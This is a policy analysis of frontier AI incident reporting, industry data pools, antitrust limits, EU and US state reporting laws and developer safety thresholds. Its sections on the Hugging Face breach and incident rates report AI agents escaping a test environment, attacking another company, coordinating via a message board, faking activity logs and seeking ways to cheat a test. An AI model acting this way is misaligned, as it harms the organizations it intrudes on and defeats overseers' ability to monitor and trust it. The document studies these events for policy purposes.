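METR works at two competing companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which could be valuable for a pool. The same people could apply one definition of a boundary violation at both and notice if one company missed events that the other recorded. The two companies can't yet be compared fairly, because METR's first assessment at OpenAI focuses on a single large training run, while its work at Anthropic covers incidents and safety practices more generally.

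### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control: each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to follow up on problems.

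The accord is voluntary, contains no penalties, and gives no agency the job of supervising the companies. It also does not tell auditors what to test, so an auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works as the company intended without checking whether its agents escape more often than a competitor's. None of the four layers requires companies to share incident data, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

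The administration met the companies again on December 3 and announced dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. They are also to announce by then a process for monitoring whether models get into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments, but the government still has not said how it would respond if one has not.

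### Would an INPO for AI work?

David Victor, a professor of public policy, argues in the Los Angeles Times for an industry-run safety pool for AI developers. He sits on INPO's advisory board, so he knows it well and probably thinks well of it. Victor distinguishes learning about new risks from punishing companies that break rules, and argues that INPO succeeded because it concentrated on learning. The nuclear industry also supplied reviewers who understood the work. In his view, a review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. AI has the advantage that a few companies do most of the frontier development, so a pool with few members could cover most of the risk.

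Staffing would be harder than it was for INPO. Victor expects that few AI companies would lend their best engineers to review a competitor, or let a competitor's engineers see their trade secrets. He thinks a well-paid permanent staff could do the work instead, since many skilled engineers worry about keeping AI under control.

This difficulty reflects a difference in how the two industries compete. In 1979 most US nuclear plants belonged to utilities with a local monopoly, so one utility could help another without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and employees. A serious accident might hurt them all, as Three Mile Island hurt every plant owner, but a smaller one could send a developer's customers to its rivals. Victor himself doubts that any AI incident so far has been bad enough to prompt serious self-regulation.

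Data from a small pool is also harder to keep confidential. Suppose three developers report their escapes, and the pool publishes only the total of 14. A developer with 2 escapes can work out that the other two had 12 between them. If it has heard that one of them had none, it knows that the third had 12. INPO's pool was larger, with dozens of owners in its early years and a database that covered many similar pumps and valves.

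Smaller AI companies fear that they will have no say. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to his biggest competitors writing them. He has an interest too, since his company would have to follow the rules, but the concern is reasonable. A required test that cost $10 million would take 0.1% of a company's annual revenue if it earned $10 billion, but 10% if it earned $100 million.

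Small developers also have the most to gain from pooled data, because they have the fewest runs of their own. A pool open only to the largest companies would exclude them, so Gomez's complaint is a stronger argument for open membership than against having a pool.

Some large companies are also unenthusiastic. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia has called the recent warnings about AI irresponsible. Yet Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, Nvidia helped write the SAFE draft, and both signed the accord. The likely result is several overlapping groups, none with data from every important company.

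Victor and Bhardwaj disagree about whether an industry body can manage without the government. Victor believes that the US government can no longer intervene credibly, so companies will have to build the system themselves. But he also writes that companies in other industries regulate themselves partly because they fear that the government will otherwise do it for them. If that fear is gone, companies have lost one of their main reasons to join. Bhardwaj argues that private cooperation works only within a wider system of public authority. INPO's history fits Bhardwaj's view better, since plant owners twice improved their database to avoid a compulsory one, and Peach Bottom's managers ignored INPO until the NRC acted.

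Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules in place of voluntary industry standards. The largest developers also support some outside regulation. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies on November 30 renewed their calls for tighter rules.

### Antitrust limits

Competitors who agree on a level of safety can also break antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and has no general exception for agreements meant to protect the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let an industry decide for itself that competition is harmful.

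An agreement can also discourage companies from improving safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the US carmakers of agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls so that none would gain an advantage by installing them early. The carmakers settled without admitting it. AI developers that agreed on a target of 0.4 escapes per 1,000 runs might lose interest in reaching 0.1, particularly if they also agreed not to advertise their safety records.

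The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do together. Having a neutral organization collect past incidents and publish combined rates carries fairly little risk, because each company remains free to choose its own target. A common minimum standard is riskier, especially if companies that fail it cannot sell their models. An agreement to delay new models would be the riskiest, because it directly limits what customers can buy. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its sharing agreement to comply with antitrust law, and the agreement's narrow scope probably helps.

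Developers cannot count on lenient treatment from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the commission is investigating several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would protect them from competitors.

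Government supervision can remove much of this antitrust risk. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commission rates, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. An AI standards body with no federal oversight could not rely on that decision. A regulator could instead set a target from pooled data, as the FAA does with engine shutdown limits, so that developers would not have to agree on one among themselves.

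## Incident reporting laws for frontier AI developers

The EU and California already require developers to report certain incidents, whether or not they join the industry pools, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. These laws will produce little data for setting targets, because the state laws mostly cover incidents in which someone dies or is injured, and none of the four laws requires developers to report how many runs their agents made. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

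### What the four laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes the code's reporting rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta has not, so it must show compliance in some other way.

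New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closely resemble California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025).

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model deployed in the EU | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | Broadly as in California | As in California |
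| What counts | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Four types of "critical safety incident" | Same four types | Same four types |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
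| Who receives the report | European AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Near misses | No separate duty | Only some cases of deception by a model | As in California | As in California |
| Internal use | Unclear for unreleased models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published lessons | No routine sharing with other developers | Yearly anonymized summary from January 2027 | Yearly report | Yearly anonymized summary, the first due by January 2029 |
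| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
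- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage. This threshold is so high that the three states probably would not require a developer to report an AI agent that hacked ten companies and caused $900 million of damage, if the agent hurt nobody and did not deceive the developer. They also would not require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt, whereas the EU's code requires a report within five days.

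Only the deception category can apply before anyone comes to harm, so only that category could bring near misses into the states' records. California's law is also inconsistent about what counts as an incident. Its whistleblower section uses a wider definition, which includes theft of model weights that leads to property damage.

The deadlines also start at different times. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, while Illinois's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A developer that noticed strange activity in May but finished investigating in July could argue in California that it discovered the incident in July, but the Illinois wording makes that argument harder.

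California and Illinois require smaller frontier developers to report incidents too, but the fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

### What the authorities learn

An incident report in California must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. These details would tell another developer very little about how to prevent a similar incident.

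Reports under the EU's code must contain much more, including the chain of events and its root cause, any related patterns the developer found while monitoring the model, and what the developer has done or recommends. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The EU could therefore build up good accounts of individual incidents, but these, like the nuclear databases of 1995, would not show how often failures happen.

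California and Illinois also require large developers to send the state, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. These summaries could reveal dangers well before an incident, but both states limit access to officials with a specific need to know. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) call this restriction confusing because the federal government is usually better placed than a state agency to act on such information.

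Little of this information will reach other developers. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law doesn't mention other developers, who will have to rely on the yearly summary. If companies report only what the law requires, the first summary could be empty, even though agents from several developers broke into other organizations' systems in 2026.

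### No duty to revise a threshold

None of the four laws requires a developer to revise a target or threshold because of another firm's incidents. California and Illinois come closest through their rules on safety frameworks. A large developer must publish a framework, review it every year, describe any criteria that would prompt an update, and comply with what it has written. (The Illinois framework rules start in 2028.)

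Under SB 53, a developer could commit in its safety framework to reviewing its own thresholds after a serious incident at a competitor, and California could then fine it for failing to hold the review. But the developer decides whether to make that commitment. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for these frameworks and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

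### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking, and it ran the models as agents in a test environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the test (Fortune, 2026).

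On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. So no reporting law played a part in finding the incident or making it public.

At the end of August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of how the agents had behaved. According to a summary by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could communicate with each other, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

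### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Arnold and Llerena tested the breach against the states' shared definition in July. They ruled out the three categories that require harm, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. That left deception, which has three conditions:

1. The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible, but in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
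2. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to bring it out. This was arguably true, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill and did not plan an attack on a real company.
3. The incident must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. They considered this the hardest condition to meet, since the actual damage was so limited.

On August 10, before METR and Redwood published their findings, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Faked activity logs make the first condition much easier to meet. Whether the breach meets the third is still debatable, but hundreds of agents joined an attack on a company unconnected to the test, which is at least some evidence of higher risk.

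The definition is flawed because a developer has to judge whether its model was deceptive, and what that implies about catastrophic risk, before it knows whether it must report. An outside investigation may be the only way to answer those questions. Arnold and Llerena make the same objection, arguing that governments need incident reports to produce this information in the first place.

OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI. It is less clear what the EU would learn about an incident that involved only unreleased models, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover such an incident, although its unreleased models may be the most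 capable and have the fewest safeguards.

The notice to the EU also did not automatically lead to an outside investigation or to lessons for other companies, because EU rules require neither. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI let them, and OpenAI limited what they could examine. They looked at 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't establish whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

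### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief recommends that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions
5. specify which data developers must preserve
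6. test safe harbors that encourage early, candid reports
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Hugging Face breach supports most of these proposals. With better attribution, Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents had attacked it. A duty to preserve data would help later investigators, particularly if agents tamper with their own logs. Independent investigators could have asked what OpenAI knew in May.

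Aviation offers a model for the third recommendation. Wei and Heim point out that the National Transportation Safety Board lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in its investigations. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, because they get access to the findings.

The second recommendation, to extend reporting laws to training and testing, would achieve little in the US unless states also lowered the level of harm at which an incident must be reported. The state laws already cover internal use, and they exclude tests only when a test is designed to bring out deception. They didn't cover the Hugging Face breach mainly because they require reports of so few kinds of incident.

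The seventh recommendation comes closest to a duty to learn from other firms. It would require a developer to fix its own failure and tell others about it, but the others would not have to change anything in response. A plan to fix one failure also does not set an acceptable rate of failures. A regulator could partly fill this gap by using the fifth recommendation to make developers keep a count of their agent runs.

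### Too many reports or too few

Near misses provide most of the information. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If AI incidents are similar, a law that required reports only of serious harm would miss nearly all of them.

The Frontier Model Forum fears that broad definitions would make useful reports hard to find, and Wei and Heim also warn against a threshold so low that reports overwhelm the authority. If developers' agents made 10 million runs a year and security controls blocked an escape attempt in one run out of 1,000, there would be 10,000 near misses a year. Spending an hour on each would take about six full-time officials, and many of the reports might describe the same few faults.

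But an authority needs only the totals (10,000 attempts in 10 million runs) to calibrate a target. Developers could file full reports only for incidents from which the authority would learn something new. Arnold and Llerena suggest collecting information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or shows a failure of safety or security.

Companies can exploit a vague test like "unexpected". In an example Wei and Heim describe, US rules did not make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over. Carmakers gave regulators misleading answers and denied that faults affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for a fault it had denied.

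Precise definitions also have loopholes. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. This suggests that details of wording matter and that reporting can change how companies behave.

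A regulator therefore has to be able to correct a definition when companies find a way around it. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving agencies limited power to do this, but SB 53 does not. The Office of Emergency Services can accept reports made under an equivalent federal law instead, but it cannot add a new kind of incident unless California's legislature amends the law.

California has not had too many incident reports so far, though that concern is reasonable. According to Mission Local, the state's SB 53 did not cover incidents in which agents from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

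### Reports from victims, and duplicates

Developers may not be the first to notice an incident. Wei and Heim give the example of aircraft that hit birds and other wildlife. Most reports of these strikes reach the FAA through one main system, but air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add details to another 7% filed by others.

California and Illinois let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so the victim of an attack could file a report. But officials must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. A report from Hugging Face might have gone unread, even though Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

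Overlapping laws can also make incidents harder to count. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other, and Wei and Heim conclude that this fragmentation makes the data hard to combine. Under the AI laws, a developer might have to report one death to Illinois within 72 hours, to the EU within 10 days and to California within 15. Adding up the authorities' anonymized totals would count that death three times. The states' shared definition helps, but they would also need a common reference number for each incident.

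### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects whoever reports an incident from some of the legal consequences. California and Illinois keep incident reports out of public-records requests, but neither state protects developers from fines or lawsuits when they report an incident.

Some evidence suggests that legal protection encourages reporting. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report for a lawsuit. Aviation's confidential reporting system also owes part of its success to legal protection. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes similar protection for AI developers. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith, so a company that joined and then stayed silent would lose money.

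Protection may not be enough to make companies join a reporting system. US railroads have a confidential system modeled on aviation's, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some later left because they found it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI, partly because developers compete closely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

Aviation's system also protects individuals, while most proposals for AI would protect companies. Pilots rarely gain much from the mistakes they report, but a developer may have saved money by testing its agents carelessly. A broad safe harbor could let the developer keep those savings while its victims pay for the damage. Hugging Face, for example, should not lose the right to sue because OpenAI sent a report to a regulator.

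A narrower safe harbor could stop lawyers from using the report itself as evidence but let victims rely on their own records. It could also exclude companies that report late or omit important facts, as Cruise did after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Even this would work poorly without a duty to preserve data, because companies that expect to be sued sometimes keep fewer records on purpose, and a safe harbor would not necessarily remove that incentive.

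GovAI's suggested pilot is sensible because nobody knows how developers would respond. A pilot limited to near misses would put fewer victims' claims at risk, and the authority could see whether it received more reports.

### Enforcement and possible changes

Outsiders can check whether a developer follows its published framework more easily than whether it has reported every incident. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said that its framework's wording was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). State officials would not say whether they were investigating. The group could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both its framework and a safety report on the model, but it would have had no comparable way to discover a missing incident report.

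California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the emergency office's view that OpenAI did not have to report may not be final. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

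From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies this as one of the main differences from the other two states' laws. The audit covers the part of the law on safety frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents is in a separate part, so an auditor might not check whether a developer had reported every incident.

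The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53. The company had opposed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. Newsom's office defends the law as designed to be updated as threats change, but the required review covers only those three definitions. The department does not have to consider whether the definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow.

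## How AI developers set safety thresholds and what incident data could add

California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but lets them choose their own thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly define theirs by what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. The few thresholds that use a rate measure the speed of AI progress, not how often something goes wrong. Incident data could already support targets for common failures, such as agents exceeding their permissions, but not for catastrophes that have never happened.

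### Thresholds for what a model can do

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. OpenAI (2026) still calls this framework the foundation of its approach, although it published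 a separate document in May on California and EU requirements.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows how the company applies a threshold. On August 7, OpenAI announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and lower levels for some less severe risks. It also sets "alert thresholds", which indicate that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Alert thresholds resemble alarm levels, but they track a model's abilities rather than its failures.

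The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage, and one concerns automated research. It has none for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic once planned to define one but dropped the category in February 2026, though it still tests for cyberattack skills.

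In April 2026, OpenAI had a safety threshold for cyber capabilities, but Anthropic did not. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High and limited access to some of its abilities. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but without a cyber threshold, Anthropic's policy did not require added safeguards on these grounds. Anthropic could still add them voluntarily.

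Two thresholds are based on the rate of AI progress. Anthropic would cross its threshold for automated research if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. OpenAI would cross one of its own if models improved five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum of five times the earlier trend for at least three months, and they tested it on Mythos Preview. On an index that combines many test scores, Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days. That is about 44 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16. They suggest that the trend could instead come from the best models across the industry. That would calibrate the threshold on pooled data, but the data would be test scores, so a developer could cross it without having any incidents.

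Developers can act on capability thresholds before anyone is hurt, but these thresholds leave out how likely harm is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm. It gives the example of a conventional safety goal that no single failure should cause loss of life. The paper argues that new practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it. Capability thresholds illustrate the problem, since a developer still has to work out how a model's capabilities translate into harm once it has safeguards and real users.

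### Adjusting to competitors

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that of the models already available. Suppose existing models enable 100 successful attacks a year, and releasing one more would raise the number to 105. The new model's marginal risk is five attacks, even if it is as dangerous as the others. If ten developers each release a model because it would add only five attacks, the total could reach 150.

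Google DeepMind considers marginal risk when deciding whether a model that could be misused is safe enough to release. If similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, its framework treats the added risk as probably low. The company can also accept weaker security than it normally recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models.

Under a similar clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

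GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

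Anthropic's policy also contains commitments that could make it more careful:

- If it clearly leads in developing a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their overall protection, and delay until it can.
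- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments depend on knowing what competitors do, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information. Pooled data would help. A developer that claims its model adds little risk is relying on a judgment about which models attackers can use and how well those models work, and records of actual misuse could show that this judgment is wrong.

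### After an incident

In 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggested that developers might update their safety levels or frameworks when they learned from each other about new risks. Developers would share near misses as well as incidents, and only contributors would receive reports. The Frontier Model Forum's later agreement seems to permit such updates but does not require them.

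The 2024 proposal also divides up the data in a way that would hinder calibration. Developers would share incidents with government, independent experts and each other, but would give usage statistics only to government, so only government could calculate incident rates. A developer could learn, for example, that a competitor had 12 incidents, but not whether they occurred in 1,000 runs or 10 million.

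Anthropic's policy does not require the company to revise a threshold after an incident, whether its own or another company's. Under an earlier version, Anthropic committed to reconsidering all capability thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards, so a more capable model triggered the review rather than a failure. The current policy requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover notable changes in safeguards and any missed goals, so Anthropic could discuss an incident in a report without changing the threshold.

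Google DeepMind comes closer to using incident data. Before releasing a model that has reached a misuse threshold, it considers the "historical incidence and severity of related events". This can include other companies' incidents, but its framework does not specify which events are related or how many would be too many. For models that can speed up AI research, the framework lists the severity of related events but not how often they occur. Google DeepMind also says it tries to learn from incidents and improve its tools and policies. OpenAI reviews the areas it tracks, either periodically or when it learns "significant new information", which could include a competitor's incident. Neither commitment requires the company to change a threshold.

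### A cyber estimate, step by step

Anterola and colleagues show how a threshold could start from expected harm, meaning the harm that would occur on average. They work through cyberattacks with a model as capable as Mythos Preview:

1. They start with the yearly cost of cybercrime without AI, about $500 billion. The estimate comes from other researchers, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, which they treat as a lower bound.
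2. They divide the total among ten types of attack, from phishing to national-scale sabotage. For each, they multiply the number of attempts by the success rate and the cost of a successful attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, or $100 billion in all.
3. They estimate how many attacks AI would add and how many of those would succeed. They assume 10% more ransomware attempts on large companies, or 5,000. They take a success rate of 60% from Mythos Preview's 6 completions in 10 simulated attacks. The added cost is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion.
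4. They add up the ten types, which gives $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public service.
5. They adjust for who has access. Publishing the model's weights would double the harm. Limiting access to vetted customers would reduce it to about $0.3 billion, and keeping the model inside the company would reduce it to almost nothing.
6. They compare the result with $1 billion, a figure borrowed from California's definition of catastrophic risk. To stay below it, safeguards would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

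The researchers acknowledge that the last comparison is loose, because California's figure is for damage from one incident, while $67.9 billion is a year's total from mostly small ones. Still, even at the low end of the cybercrime estimate, public access adds $13.6 billion in harm, well above $1 billion. The result for vetted customers is much weaker because it depends on access figures the researchers chose themselves.

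A bigger problem for setting a capability threshold is that the model's measured skill has little effect on the total. The added harm falls from $67.9 billion to $55.9 billion at GPT-5.5's success rate of 20%, and to $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from cheaper, more common crimes such as phishing and email fraud, where the researchers assumed both the extra attempts and the success rate. So either the estimate supports controlling access to much weaker models too, or the assumptions about common crimes are too high.

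The 60% figure is also uncertain because it comes from 6 successes in 10 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88%. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview found 3 successes in 10, a rate that would lower the total by $9 billion. The paper's separate calculation, which multiplies the chances of success at each stage of an attack, gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve the sevenfold difference between this and the 60% figure.

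Their proposed threshold would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the simulated attack, within a fixed computing budget, at a rate distinguishable from zero, regardless of the dollar figure. The rate counts as distinguishable from zero if the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero. They intend this test to prevent one lucky result from deciding the matter, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have about a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts. Running 100 attempts would raise that chance to more than 99%.

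### Which inputs incident data could replace

Most of the inputs are the researchers' own judgment, and the paper says so. Some could come from records instead:

| Input | Present basis | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of cybercrime, $500 billion | Outside estimate from victim surveys and security spending | Better surveys, reconciled with reported losses |
| Division among ten types of attack | Judgment, fitted to the total | Breach records, insurance claims, ransom payments |
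| Extra attempts due to AI, 2% to 20% | Judgment | Records of AI-assisted attacks, expert panels |
| Success rate against large companies, 60% | Ten simulated attacks | More simulations, records of real attempts |
| Success rates for other attacks, 0.1% to 30% | Judgment | Simulations and records of real attempts |
| Effect of restricting access | Judgment | Audits of identity checks, jailbreaks, hijacked accounts and stolen models |
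| Attacks that AI helps defenders stop | Left out | A matching estimate for defense |

Anterola and colleagues hope that reports under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 will become an invaluable source of incident data. SB 53 is unlikely to help much. Phishing losses make up the largest part of the estimate, and they would stay unreported because they fall far short of the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

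Better data on common crimes would have to combine developers' records with loss reports from victims, banks and insurers. A developer can see that someone used its model to write phishing messages but usually cannot see whether a victim paid. Those reporting the loss may not know that the criminal used AI. If both groups recorded dates and methods in the same form, a researcher could at least check whether a surge in losses followed a surge in misuse.

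### Ten runs out of 122

Developers and testers can directly observe when agents exceed their limits. In 122 agent runs of July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, 10 contained unsanctioned actions on the live internet. That is a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%.

This is good evidence that such actions were not an isolated event under the test conditions, but it does not give an operating rate, the rate in ordinary use. The runs took place with safeguards off, and safeguards would have blocked some of the violations. The testers also chose the tasks, and customers' tasks may give an agent far fewer reasons or chances to go where it should not. A regulator therefore could not directly compare 82 per 1,000 with a target of 0.2 per 1,000.

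The runs also involved two models, and a combined rate can hide a large difference between them. If each model had made 61 runs, the ten violations could have split evenly, for a rate of about 8% each, or nine to one, for rates of about 15% and 2%.

Tests of this size also cannot confirm a strict target. Even with no violations in 122 runs, the upper limit on the violation rate would be about 25 per 1,000, more than a hundred times the target of 0.2 per 1,000. Tests are better for comparing models under the same conditions. Testers would need about 550 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model had cut the rate from 8% to 4%. A government institute could reasonably do that, and the result would show whether a developer's training was making its agents more obedient.

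### Three breached organizations

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organizations. As with crash reports, the count alone does not give a rate. Three runs out of 1,000 would be 15 times the hypothetical target of 0.2 per 1,000 runs, while three out of 100,000 would be well within it.

A regulator would need to know which runs to count when calculating the breach rate. Runs without an internet connection could hardly have breached anyone, so including them would make the rate look too low. The regulator would also need to know whether one run breached several organizations or several runs breached the same one. Even with three separate breaches and a known number of runs, the rate would be uncertain because of chance: a count of three is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 breaches.

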